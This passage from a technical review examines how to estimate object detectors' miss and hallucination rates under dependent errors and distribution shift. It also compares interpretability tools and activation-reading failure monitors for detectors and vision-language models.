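Other methods allow some detectors or tests to make the same mistakes, but the analyst first needs to know which ones do. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, tested whether an analyst can learn this from the data. They simulated four medical tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients, under 504 combinations of conditions, and fitted a model that wrongly assumed the four tests made errors independently.

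The model overestimated the detection rates of the two dependent tests by a median of 9 percentage points, and by about 40 points or more in the worst 2.5% of cases. Standard checks of the model's fit identified the dependent pair only 10% to 12% of the time and wrongly flagged the other pair 50% to 65% of the time. This is probably because the model treats agreement as a sign of accuracy. Two tests that share their errors agree often, so the model rates them as accurate and then can't easily account for the agreement between the other two. The checks were better at detecting that something was wrong, but they still missed the problem in a quarter to a third of cases.

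In *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) added a term to the model for each pair of tests with linked errors. This greatly reduced the bias when they specified which pairs to link. Even then, the correct model overestimated one test's detection rate by 7 points on average in simulations based on childhood tuberculosis with 2,000 patients. The bias was smaller with 5,000 patients.

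They also tried including every pair and letting the model shrink the unnecessary terms towards zero. This worked reasonably well when they allowed linked errors only among people with the disease. When they also allowed them among healthy people, only 78% of the runs reached a stable answer, and the estimates were clearly biased. A detector may well have both kinds of linked error, as shared misses and shared hallucinations.

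With many classifiers, it is easier to infer which ones err together. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015) uses the fact that, if errors are independent, the covariance cᵢⱼ between classifiers i and j is a product vᵢvⱼ, so cᵢⱼcₖₗ = cᵢₗcₖⱼ for any four classifiers. The method measures how far each pair departs from this equality and sorts the classifiers into groups. On a set of classifiers for finding DNA mutations, the groups it found without labels resembled the pattern of shared errors measured with labels.

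The method assumes that classifiers in a group depend on a common hidden signal, and that the signals of different groups are independent given the truth. Jaffe and colleagues note that this model is not identifiable in general. If all the classifiers depend on the same signal, their outputs look exactly like those of independent classifiers for which that signal is the truth.

This also explains what went wrong with detectors A and B. Both responded only to visible objects. A did find 80% of those, so the estimate was accurate for visible objects but wrong for all objects. If every detector responds only to visible objects, no model of the dependence between them can recover the difference between these two detection rates.

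Still, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* reports that assuming independence, even wrongly, is much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth.

### Images from a new place

A similar limit applies to methods that learn from labelled images from one place and then estimate accuracy on unlabelled images from another. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg et al.) proves that no method can estimate a classifier's accuracy on the new images without assumptions about how they differ from the old ones, even with unlimited labelled images from the first place and unlimited unlabelled images from the second.

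Accuracy can be estimated for every possible classifier only if the assumptions allow only one way for labels to depend on images. Suppose instead that everything known about the new images is consistent with two different sets of correct labels, and that a classifier matches the first set wherever the two differ. Its error rate is lower if the first set is correct than if the second is, but the images and the classifier's outputs are the same either way. An estimator that uses only the images and outputs must give the same estimate in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one.

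For example, suppose that a photograph of a parking bay either looks full or looks empty, and that the detector reports a car whenever the bay looks full. In a labelled car park, half the bays hold cars, 80% of the bays with cars look full, and so do 10% of the empty ones. In a new car park, only 24% of the bays look full. There are two common ways to explain the change:

- **Label shift:** cars are rarer, but full and empty bays look the way they did before.
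- **Covariate shift:** the mix of photographs has changed, but each kind of photograph means what it did before. A bay that looks full holds a car 89% of the time, and a bay that looks empty holds one 18% of the time.

| | Label shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Bays that look full | 24% | 24% |
| Bays that hold a car | 20% | 35% |
| Miss rate | 20% | 39% |
| Bays the detector gets wrong | 12% | 16% |

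Both columns contain the same photographs, but some of the correct labels differ. A method that is right under label shift is wrong under covariate shift, and vice versa. This is why Garg and colleagues also conclude that no single method works for every kind of shift. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that it is generally difficult or impossible to tell from unlabelled data which kind has occurred.

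The same photograph can have two correct labels if it is unclear. For example, a dark shape behind a hedge may or may not be a car. Even when each new image has only one reasonable label, an estimator built without labelled images of fog has no data on how often the detector is right in fog. A person can supply that information by labelling the foggy images.

The theorem implies that estimates work only when their assumptions are close to the truth. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that such methods commonly assume covariate shift. *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with Confidence Optimal Transport* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) states that it assumes both covariate shift and no change in how common each class is. Its method's average error was between 1.8 and 2.9 percentage points on three image benchmarks. But all the test images were artificially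 corrupted copies of standard ones, and corruption such as blurring doesn't change an image's label or how common each class is.

Garg and colleagues found larger errors when the new data were less familiar. On a benchmark of living things, one version of average thresholded confidence had an average error of 4.2 points when the test images showed the same subtypes as the training images, and 11.4 points when they showed new subtypes of the same classes. For average confidence, the error rose from 10.5 to 26.1 points.

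*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit for classifiers that return sets of possible labels, as conformal methods do. Without labeled examples from the new distribution, a rule that is reliable for every class under all possible shifts must return needlessly large sets under some of them.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

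Labels remove the ambiguity, but a labelled test can still miss a rare failure. Suppose that a detector fails with probability r on each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still consistent with a perfect result, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A perfect score on 300 trials shows only that the failure rate is probably below 1%. To show that it is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs about 4.7 million trials in total.

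A camera running at 30 frames per second records three million frames in 28 hours, but neighbouring frames are far from independent trials. The trials also have to resemble the conditions of use, and someone has to label them. At ten seconds per image, labelling three million images would take one person about four years of full-time work.

The bound applies separately to each kind of object. To show that a detector misses fewer than 1% of wheelchair users, a tester needs about 300 of them, and the detector must detect every one.

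Han and colleagues use essentially the same calculation to find the smallest useful number of labelled examples from a new place. Suppose a classifier with 80 classes outputs a set of possible labels for each input, and the set should include the correct label at least 90% of the time for every class, with 95% confidence overall. Their method needs at least 77 labelled examples of each class. If a class has fewer, the method has to include that class in every set.

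These calculations assume that failures turn up at random, so a failure that only special inputs trigger can escape any amount of ordinary testing.

### What restores inference

An independent sensor can reveal a blind spot that detectors share. Suppose a radar finds half of the objects in the capture–recapture example, whether or not the cameras can see them. It finds 50 of the 100 visible objects and 10 of the 20 invisible ones. Detector A has found 40 of these 60, so its estimated recall is 67%, which is correct. This works only if the radar reports no false objects and its misses are unrelated to A's.

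Ecologists use a similar approach. *Determining Occurrence Dynamics when False Positives Occur* describes surveys that combine uncertain records, such as droppings that could belong to another species, with certain ones, such as trapped animals. But certainty is sometimes hard to get. *Improving geographically extensive acoustic survey designs for modeling species occurrence* discusses a survey that used bats caught in nets to check identifications from sound recordings. It describes catching bats as invasive and costly, and calls it debatable whether even a captured bat counts as a true detection.

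Labelled samples are more direct. In the car park with covered cars, an observer could visit 300 randomly chosen bays from the group with the low detection rate. If 50 of them hold cars, about a sixth of that group, or 10% of all bays, is occupied. The estimated miss rate is then 34%, with a 95% interval of about 31% to 37%. Without the visits, it could be anywhere from 20% to 62%.

Katsis, Rhinehart and colleagues (2025), in *A comparison of statistical methods for deriving occupancy estimates*, tested the value of labels on recordings of howler monkeys from 58 places in Belize. A classifier had scored each clip for monkey calls. When they applied Royle and Link's model to the classifier's answers alone, different sets of error rates fit the data equally well. Adding clips that a person had checked reduced this ambiguity. A simpler approach also worked well. A person listened to ten clips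 from each place, the highest-scoring one from every third day, and the researchers fitted a standard occupancy model to the results. This suits howler monkeys, because one loud call is enough to show they are present. It would be a poor way to find an object detector's misses, because the objects it misses don't get high scores.

When neither an independent sensor nor labels are available, the observer can report a range instead of a single figure. For the car park, the outputs are consistent with a miss rate between 20% and 62%, if the bays with the high detection rate hold cars. Outside knowledge can narrow the range. If the owner is sure that covered cars fill at most 5% of the bays, the range becomes 20% to 28%.

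Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues reported such a range for Kosovo. Their estimate rose from 9,691 to 12,942 casualties when they assumed that people missing from the Human Rights Watch list had 30% lower odds of appearing on the American Bar Association's list.

Another option is to estimate only the number of individuals whose chance of capture exceeds some threshold, as Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016) propose in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*. In their simulations, this number was often a better estimate of the whole population than a direct estimate, because the direct estimate was so unstable. The equivalent for a detector would be its miss rate among objects that it finds in at least, say, one look in ten. An engineer could estimate this rate from outputs if hallucinations were rare, but would have to report it as a miss rate for detectable objects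 only.

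## What do a detector's internals explain that its outputs do not?

Labelled images can show that a detector missed a car behind a hedge, but not why. The network may never have proposed a box around the car, it may have proposed one but scored it as background, or non-maximum suppression (NMS) may have discarded a correct box. The output is the same in each case, but an engineer might fix the NMS problem by changing one setting, whereas the other two probably require retraining.

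### Six types of error

*TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool that sorts a detector's errors by comparing its final boxes with the ground truth. It needs no access to the network. The last column of this table shows how much each type of error costs Mask R-CNN, a close relative of Faster R-CNN, on COCO:

| Type of error | Definition | Gain in mAP from fixing it |
|---|---|---|
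| Classification | A box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with an object of another class | 3.3 |
| Localisation | A box has an IoU of 0.1 to 0.5 with an object of the right class | 6.2 |
| Both | A box has an IoU of 0.1 to 0.5 with an object of another class | 1.2 |
| Duplicate | A higher-scoring box has already matched the same object | 0.2 |
| Background | A box has an IoU of at most 0.1 with every object | 4.1 |
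| Missed | An object has no matching box, and no classification or localisation error accounts for it | 7.0 |

To calculate each gain, TIDE fixes one type of error, leaves the rest alone and recalculates the mAP. In the street scene, where the AP is 0.69, detection C is a background error and the car behind the hedge is a missed object. Deleting C raises the AP to 0.75. TIDE fixes missed objects by removing them from the ground truth, which alone raises the AP to 0.92. Doing both raises it to 1, a gain of 0.31, although the separate gains of 0.06 and 0.23 add up to only 0.29. For the same reason, Mask R-CNN's six gains add up to 22 points, while fixing everything would add 38.3.

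Older tools corrected error types one after another, and Bolya and colleagues show that this exaggerates the effect of whichever type is corrected last. They also found that bad labels had caused 30 of Mask R-CNN's 100 most confident localisation errors and 50 of its 100 most confident background errors.

TIDE's types describe how errors appear in a detector's outputs, but usually not what causes them. A localisation error, for example, usually doesn't come from the part of the network that positions boxes.

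### Five internal causes of a miss

Miller and colleagues trace each miss back through the stages that turn candidates into final boxes. Their procedure starts from an object that the detector is known to have missed, and uses an IoU of 0.5 and a minimum score of 0.3:

1. Look for candidates that overlap the object well enough after the network has adjusted their edges. If there are none, go to step 5.
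2. If any of these candidates has a high enough score for the right class, the network had a correct box and NMS discarded it.
3. Otherwise, if any of them has a high enough score for another class, the classifier confused the object with that class.
4. Otherwise, the classifier mistook the object for background.
5. If a candidate overlapped the object well enough before the adjustment, the adjustment spoiled it. If not, the network never proposed a suitable box.

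Suppose a candidate overlaps the car behind the hedge with an IoU of 0.6, but its highest score is 0.1, for "car". The procedure stops at step 4. The network had a box in the right place but classified its contents as background.

Miller and colleagues applied this to Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, which missed 29% and 33% of the objects in COCO. They also used ExDark, a set of photographs taken in poor light. The causes of the misses were:

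| Cause | Faster R-CNN, COCO | RetinaNet, COCO | Faster R-CNN, ExDark | RetinaNet, ExDark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suitable proposal | 20.0% | 5.9% | 7.1% | 0.0% |
| Bad box adjustment | 2.5% | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| Confusion with another class | 12.2% | 9.5% | 23.0% | 20.4% |
| Confusion with background | 58.2% | 77.9% | 54.0% | 66.9% |
| Suppression of a correct box | 7.1% | 6.6% | 13.6% | 12.7% |

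Miller and colleagues attribute the last three causes to the classifier, which makes it responsible for 77.5% of Faster R-CNN's misses on COCO and 94% of RetinaNet's. They count suppression as a classifier failure because NMS discards a correct box only when the classifier has scored a worse box higher. If suppression were excluded, the classifier's shares would be 70.4% and 87.4%.

Faster R-CNN fails to propose a box for an object more often than RetinaNet does because its first stage discards most candidates. In RetinaNet, the classifier does this filtering, so it rejects real objects more often than Faster R-CNN's classifier does.

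The comparison with TIDE shows that outputs can mislead. TIDE counted about 40% of the misses as localisation errors, with or without a wrong class, yet bad box adjustment caused at most 2.5% of all misses. The classifier caused most of the apparent localisation errors. For example, a car might have a well-placed candidate with a score of 0.6 and a badly placed one with a score of 0.8. NMS keeps the second and discards the first, so the output contains only the badly placed box. An engineer seeing that box might try to improve the adjustment stage, which had worked correctly.

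The mix of causes also changed on images from robots. In one dataset, a person turned books, bottles and cups in front of a humanoid robot. Confusion with another class rose to about 56% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 64% of RetinaNet's, probably because the detectors had rarely seen these objects from such angles. In another dataset, robots searched tunnels and caves for objects such as backpacks and fire extinguishers, and confusion with background caused 83% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 95% of RetinaNet's. Causes other than background confusion accounted for 41% of Faster R-CNN's misses on COCO but only 17.5% underground. However, the underground detectors had trained on different images with different classes, so the surroundings may not explain the whole change.

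### What the tracing procedure leaves open

The procedure finds the stage where the network lost an object, but not why that stage failed. If the classifier scores a car as background, the cause could be the classifier itself or poor feature maps from earlier layers. Miller and colleagues don't count the earlier layers as a possible cause because those layers don't locate or classify anything. When they tried three versions of these layers, the mix of causes barely changed, but all three had similar designs.

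The procedure also needs ground truth, so it can explain known misses but not find new ones. RetinaNet scores most of its 163,206 candidates as background, nearly always correctly, and nothing in the procedure distinguishes the few that contain a missed object. One possible clue, from Miller and colleagues, is that whenever Faster R-CNN confused an object with background, its first stage had scored the region as likely to contain an object. A monitor could treat such disagreements between the stages as warnings, but the first stage always passes on 1,000 regions, most of which contain no missed object.

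The method requires only the candidate boxes before and after adjustment and their class scores, not the weights, gradients or feature maps. A supplier could therefore let customers use it to diagnose misses without releasing the network.

Miller and colleagues designed the procedure for detectors that start from a grid of boxes, so it doesn't cover transformer-based detectors such as DETR. *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion* (2024) reconstructs the input image from DETR's activations at successive stages. In its examples, objects that DETR missed, including a bicycle and some potted plants, gradually faded from the reconstructions. This suggests that DETR filters such objects out over several stages rather than at a single point.

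Sometimes the input explains a detector's failures. *SparseVoxelDet* (2026) describes a drone detector for event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of full images. The detector missed 302 drones completely, and none of their true boxes contained any active pixels. In 302 successful detections, the boxes contained at least 14 active pixels and typically 232. The camera had recorded nothing where the missed drones were, so studying the network would not have explained the misses.

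### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that influenced a particular detection. It can show, for example, that a detector recognises skis partly from the ski poles. D-RISE, the masking method from Petsiuk and colleagues, makes such a map from masked copies of the image. It scores how closely a candidate detection from a masked copy matches the original by multiplying the IoU of their boxes by the similarity of their class probabilities. If the detector also estimates whether a box contains an object, D-RISE multiplies by that estimate too.

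Gradient-based methods calculate the influence from inside the network. *ODAM* (Zhao and Chan, 2023) uses the feature maps Aₖ and one number from the detection, Y, such as its score for "person". The heat map is

H = ReLU(Σₖ wₖ ∘ Aₖ)

where wₖ is the gradient of Y with respect to Aₖ, smoothed over neighbouring positions. The symbol ∘ means multiplying position by position, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. A place is bright on the map if the features there are active and strengthening them would raise Y. Grad-CAM, an older method designed for image classifiers, averages each gradient over the whole image. Its map for one person therefore tends to highlight everyone in the picture.

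To test whether a map is faithful to the detector, researchers often use deletion and insertion. In the deletion test, they replace pixels with random values, starting with those that the map ranks highest, and record how quickly the detection's score falls. In the insertion test, they start from an empty image and add the highest-ranked pixels first. Zhao and Chan compared the methods on COCO, using a detector called FCOS:

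| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Brightest point is inside the object's box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 92.8 | 36.8 | 26.7% |
| D-RISE | 73.4 | 43.4 | 82.6% |
| ODAM | 72.7 | 50.3 | 91.9% |

ODAM took about 2 milliseconds per detection, while D-RISE took about 3 minutes per image. ODAM was clearly better on insertion but only slightly better on deletion. The last column is weaker evidence, because a detector that relies on ski poles to find skis should produce a map that is bright outside the box.

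A newer comparison found less difference in faithfulness. Xiang, Li and Dai (2026), in *EIVE*, tested both methods on five transformer-based detectors. When they measured the effect on class scores on COCO, ODAM did better on insertion for four of the five detectors, and D-RISE did better on deletion for three. On ExDark's dark photographs, D-RISE did better on both tests for both detectors tested. On DETR with COCO images, ODAM took 0.17 seconds per object and D-RISE took 18 seconds. Access to gradients therefore seems to make explanations much faster to produce but not consistently more faithful.

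Xiang and colleagues' own method, EIVE, uses the network's attention weights, which determine how much each part of the image contributes to each detection. It took 0.04 seconds on DETR. On COCO, it beat both ODAM and D-RISE on insertion for all five detectors, but on deletion for only one.

These tests are less reliable when researchers use them to compare different detections. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) found a correlation of 0.76 between D-RISE's deletion scores and the strength of the detection. Strong detections appeared to have less faithful maps, but this may only be because their scores had further to fall. Comparing several methods on the same detections, as Zhao and Chan did, largely avoids the problem.

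A more direct test is to create an error with a known cause. Petsiuk and colleagues trained a YOLOv3 detector on images in which they had put a blue dot at the corner of the box around every fire hydrant. When they moved the dot, the detector sometimes hallucinated a hydrant, and D-RISE's map correctly highlighted the dot. When they removed the dots, the detector's accuracy on hydrants fell by about 11% in relative terms. The drop in accuracy revealed a problem, and D-RISE identified the cause using only the detector's outputs on masked images.

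### Explaining an object that has no detection

Both methods explain a chosen output. D-RISE needs a detection to compare with the results from masked images, and ODAM needs a number whose gradient it can calculate. If the detector returns nothing for a pedestrian, neither method has an obvious output to explain.

With D-RISE, a person can draw the target box by hand. When Petsiuk and colleagues did this for a missed backpack, the saliency map highlighted its straps. They suggest that in such cases the detector recognises some of the object's features but loses the object later, for instance during NMS. A blank map would suggest that it had never learned the features. NMS is probably not the cause, since Miller and colleagues found that it caused only about 7% of misses on COCO. More probably, the classifier gave a well-placed candidate too low a score.

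Petsiuk and colleagues say that gradient-based methods can't explain a miss because the calculation has no starting point. This is true if the method starts from the final boxes. But most missed objects in Miller and colleagues' study had a well-placed candidate box, and an engineer with full access could calculate the gradient of that box's "backpack" score. Either way, someone first has to know that the detector missed a backpack and where it was.

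Most evidence about the accuracy of these maps comes from successful detections. Zhao and Chan tested only detections with an IoU above 0.9, and Xiang and colleagues tested only correct ones with an IoU and confidence above 0.5. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (2024) tested its method on failures, but only on boxes with the wrong class or position. In one example, the sky behind an object had led the detector to classify the object as a bird.

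*Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search* (2024) examines missed objects. Its maps suggest that the detector missed one object because of a corkboard in the surroundings, and had trouble telling a bear from similar objects. The method is black-box, so this kind of explanation doesn't require access to the network's internals.

### Features and circuits

Saliency maps show where in an image the evidence for a detection is, but not what the network computes from it. Another approach is to look for features, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as internal objects that correspond to concepts and that researchers can manipulate. A circuit is a small part of the network that carries out a particular task.

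Researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each set of activations from a few units in a large dictionary. They then infer what each unit represents from the inputs that activate it most strongly.

In *BlueGlass*, Nandigramwar, Qutub and Scholl (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from one of the later stages of the detector Grounding DINO, then looked at the 64 COCO detections that most activated each of its units. Some units responded to animals and others to parts of objects. One responded to hands, and it was often active when the detector reported a knife or a mobile phone, even in images where the object was absent or unclear. Nandigramwar and colleagues suggest that the detector sometimes uses a hand as a shortcut for predicting what it might be holding.

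This is a plausible explanation for some hallucinations, but the study doesn't measure how many. It also doesn't switch the unit off to see whether the false knives disappear. Since people hold knives and phones, a unit that responds to hands would often be active alongside those predictions even if it didn't cause them. Another autoencoder might not find the same unit, because there is more than one way to divide a network's activity into sparse features, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out.

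Tests of inputs and outputs can also find shortcuts like this one. A tester could cover the hand and see whether the detector still reports a knife. *ContextShift* (2026) tests the influence of surroundings more systematically by placing objects in backgrounds where they are more or less likely to appear. Detectors did best when the match between object and background was intermediate, and found fewer objects in both unlikely and very likely surroundings.

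Research on image classifiers has gone further in some respects. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats each feature as a hypothesis, tested by changing the feature and observing the model's behaviour. *EXP-CAM* (2025) describes earlier work in which researchers extracted circuits from vision models and made targeted edits that changed predictions and improved robustness. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) links neurons in plant classifiers to background features, but it used datasets that earlier tests had already shown to be biased. Output tests can reveal such bias clearly. In one that the paper cites, a classifier trained on only eight background pixels per image reached 49% accuracy, when chance was 2.6%.

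None of these studies shows that analysing features or circuits found or repaired a detector failure that output tests had missed. Internal information has helped with a known failure, which is that NMS tends to discard correct boxes in crowds. Zhao and Chan changed NMS to also compare the boxes' heat maps. If two boxes overlap heavily but have very different maps, they probably belong to different people, and the detector keeps both. On photographs of crowds with an average of 23 people, this raised FCOS's recall from 93.2% to 95.5% and Faster R-CNN's from 90.3% to 91.5%. Average precision also rose, by 1.5 and 1.2 points. Some of the gain may come from extra training that made the maps of different people more distinct.

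## Do monitors that read internal activations predict failures better?

A monitor can use a detector's activations even if nobody understands what they represent. It only has to learn which patterns tend to accompany failures. Engineers usually build one in four steps:

1. Run the detector on images that have ground truth, and record its activations at one or more layers.
2. Compare the detector's boxes with the ground truth, and label each image as a failure or a success.
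3. Train a classifier to predict that label from the activations.
4. Run the classifier alongside the detector in use, and raise an alarm whenever the predicted chance of failure exceeds a threshold.

The detector's weights don't change. The monitor can only warn of the kind of failure the engineers defined in step 2. Both monitors below count an image as a failure if the detector misses at least one important object, so an alarm doesn't show how many objects the detector missed or where they are.

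### A monitor for LiDAR detection

Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (*TRIM*, 2026) built a monitor for CenterPoint, which detects road users in LiDAR scans. They used the nuScenes driving dataset and looked only at a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car. They counted a frame as a failure if any road user in the corridor had no predicted box of the right class within 3 metres. About 15% of the test frames were failures.

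CenterPoint's activations form a stack of grids called channels. TRIM reduces each channel to five numbers: its mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles. The best version uses 384 channels from the earlier parts of CenterPoint, which gives 1,920 numbers per frame. A separate small network then takes the numbers from four consecutive frames, covering 1.5 seconds, and outputs a probability of failure.

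| Monitor | AUROC | Successful frames flagged when it catches 95% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Highest confidence score in the frame | 0.436 | 95.7% |
| Distance from the activations of successful frames | 0.617 | 87.4% |
| TRIM, one frame | 0.686 | 81.8% |
| TRIM, four frames | 0.704 | 75.9% |

TRIM did best, but its false alarms would make it hard to use alone. The test set had 918 failures and 5,101 successes. To catch 95% of the failures, TRIM would raise about 870 correct alarms and 3,870 false ones, flagging 79% of frames. Only 18% of those alarms would be correct, compared with 15% if alarms were raised at random. At a threshold that catches half the failures, about 27% of alarms would be correct. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend TRIM as one signal among several.

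The confidence score did worse than chance because the researchers rated a frame as risky if its highest-scoring box had a low score. They suggest that failures probably occur more often in frames with many objects, which also tend to have higher maximum scores. For example, a detector is more likely to miss someone at a junction with 30 road users than on a road with one distant car. But it is also more likely to find at least one easy object at the junction and give it a score near 1, so the confidence rule would rate the junction as safer.

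Reversing the rule would have given an AUROC of 1 − 0.436 = 0.564. A monitor trained on labelled frames would have learned the right direction, and it could also have counted the boxes, which is a more direct measure of how busy a scene is. The gap between 0.436 and 0.704 therefore greatly overstates the value of reading activations.

TRIM may itself respond mainly to difficult scenes. One version predicted CenterPoint's failures half a second ahead (AUROC 0.697) about as well as it detected current ones (0.692). Yatbaz and colleagues point out that errors lasting several frames could also explain the similar scores.

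### Comparing a detector with a second vision model

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, present KGFP, a monitor that compares YOLOv8's activations with features from DINO, a general vision model that learned from unlabelled images. KGFP condenses each set of features into a list of 64 numbers and calculates the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

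s = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Training makes s high for images in which YOLOv8 finds every person and low for images in which it misses someone. If the lists had only two numbers each, a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3) would give s = 24/25, or 0.96, while a = (3, 4) and b = (−4, 3) would give s = 0. KGFP accepts an image if s is above 0.843, a threshold chosen to reject 5% of the images in which YOLOv8 found everyone.

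The researchers then measured YOLOv8's recall for people in the images that each monitor accepted. The shifted images showed cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and scenes in bad weather.

| Monitor | Reads YOLOv8's activations | Uses DINO | Learns from labelled failures | Recall, COCO | Recall, shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accepts every image) | No | No | No | 64.3% | 29.1% |
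| KNN | Yes | No | No | 65.1% | 32.8% |
| ViM | Yes | No | No | 65.5% | 32.4% |
| DINO-ViM | No | Yes | No | 65.2% | 31.7% |
| DINO-MLP | No | Yes | Yes | 69.1% | 30.0% |
| KGFP | Yes | Yes | Yes | 84.5% | 34.2% |

KNN and the two ViM monitors measure how unusual an image's features are compared with those of images on which YOLOv8 succeeded. On COCO they were little better than accepting every image, because YOLOv8 often misses people in ordinary photographs.

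KGFP raises recall by rejecting images, because the people in rejected images no longer count. It doesn't find any of the people the detector missed. A monitor that rejected crowded photographs would probably raise recall too, because crowds contain many small and partly hidden people. Such a monitor would only need to count YOLOv8's "person" boxes, but Zimmermann and colleagues didn't test one.

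The gain on shifted images was only five points. The paper's conclusion gives a recall of 85% on both ordinary and unfamiliar images, but its results table contradicts this. In bad weather, the condition that matters most for driving, recall rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. On sketches, KGFP's recall was only 29.5%, compared with 34.1% for ViM. KGFP still ranked shifted images fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.80 compared with 0.93 on COCO. Some of the low recall may therefore be due to the threshold, which the researchers set on COCO and left unchanged.

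### What the comparisons isolate

TRIM differs from the confidence rule in reading activations and in learning from labelled failures. KGFP differs from KNN in its labels and its use of DINO. So neither comparison shows how much internal access contributes.

Some narrower comparisons are more useful. When Yatbaz and colleagues kept the activations the same and used a single frame, training on labelled failures raised the AUROC from 0.617 to 0.679. In the KGFP study, DINO-MLP was trained on the same labels as KGFP but did not use YOLOv8's activations, and its recall was 15 points lower. The angle accounts for little of that gap, since replacing it with an ordinary classifier lowered KGFP's recall only to 83.7%.

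The 15-point gap is the best evidence in either study that internal access helps, but it may instead come from KGFP's more detailed input. DINO-MLP received one summary of 768 numbers for the whole image, while KGFP also received YOLOv8's feature maps, with grids as fine as 80 by 80. A small person at the edge of a photograph could disappear from the summary but remain in the maps. A second network with detailed maps of its own might have closed much of the gap without using YOLOv8's activations. The black-box miss predictor from Yang and colleagues at Tongji University is a network of this kind, but Zimmermann and colleagues didn't include it.

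Neither study includes a trained monitor that reads the detector's full list of boxes, so their results don't show whether the activations contained any useful information that was missing from the list.

### Detectors with and without internal features

Nakaya, Higuchi and Ishida (2026) come closer to the right comparison in *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors*. They built two programs to predict whether each box from YOLOv8n, a small version of YOLOv8, was correct and, if not, what kind of error it was. One used the detector's final outputs and the box's position and size, and the other also used the detector's internal features.

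They ran 16 tests, covering two datasets, two pairs of random seeds and four stages of training. Internal features made the program better at identifying errors in 15 of them. The benefit depended on the type of error:

| Type of error | Tests in which internal features helped, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Background | 16 |
| Duplicate | 16 |
| Localisation | 16 |
| Localisation and class | 12 |
| Class | 2 |

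The detector's class scores probably already contain most of what a program needs to recognise a wrong class. Internal features helped rank boxes by risk, but usually didn't give a better estimate of how likely each box was to be wrong. They improved the Brier score, the average squared gap between a predicted probability and the actual outcome, in only 4 of the 16 tests.

This is good evidence that activations can add information beyond a box's own outputs. However, the 16 tests share two datasets and a single detector design, so they are far from independent. The detectors had trained on at most a quarter of the available images, and a fully trained detector might leave less for a monitor to find. Nakaya and colleagues also judged only boxes that the detector had reported, so the tests don't cover objects it missed.

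A fuller set of outputs can help with misses. Zhou and Jia (2026), in *Choosing Supervised Post-Processing for Frozen Person Detectors*, trained a classifier on Faster R-CNN's candidate boxes and class probabilities, then used its scores to choose the final boxes. They tested it on 319 photographs of crowds containing 7,246 people:

| Method of choosing final boxes | People found | Unmatched boxes |
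|---|---|---|
| The detector's default | 5,684 | 1,342 |
| Best method without a trained classifier | 5,848 | 1,387 |
| Trained classifier | 6,004 | 1,366 |
| Classifier using MetaDetect-style statistics | 6,002 | 1,392 |

The trained classifier found 320 more people than the default without reading any of the network's feature maps. Compared with the best untrained method, it found 300 people whom that method had missed and missed 144 whom that method had found, a net gain of 156. The classifier brought no improvement in the main test on another dataset, MIAP.

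More information didn't always help. On a separate set of 320 photographs, a classifier that used two class probabilities for each candidate found 5,767 people. It found 5,708 when it used all 91 probabilities, and 5,719 when it also used the box's position and shape. Adding three numbers that compared each candidate with the detector's final boxes raised the total to 5,994 but also produced 96 more unmatched boxes. The rest of the output list was therefore more useful than many extra details about a single candidate. TRIM's confidence rule uses only the highest score in the list.

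### Hallucinations in vision-language models

Researchers have made more of these comparisons on vision-language models that describe images. Such a model hallucinates when it names an object that isn't in the image. *HalluWord* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.922 for a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, and 0.698 for a score based on the probability of each word. But only the probe was trained on labels, so the comparison has the same flaw as TRIM's.

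Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, tested a much simpler signal. Models tend to hallucinate late in a description, so the researchers ranked each object by how late its name appeared. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, position alone had an AUROC of 0.834. Dividing it by the length of the description raised this to 0.847, above all five of the internal methods they tested, the best of which scored 0.840. These are the averages over six models:

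| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probability of the word | 0.703 |
| Entropy of the word probabilities | 0.719 |
| Position in the description | 0.797 |
| Best internal method | 0.813 |

Two of the internal methods measure attention, and both depend mostly on an object's position in the output. Asking LLaVA-1.5-13B to describe the least obvious objects first made hallucinations appear earlier and reduced both methods to nearly chance. Both also worked almost as well when the image was replaced with a blank one. A monitor that reads activations can therefore provide little information beyond what is already in the output.

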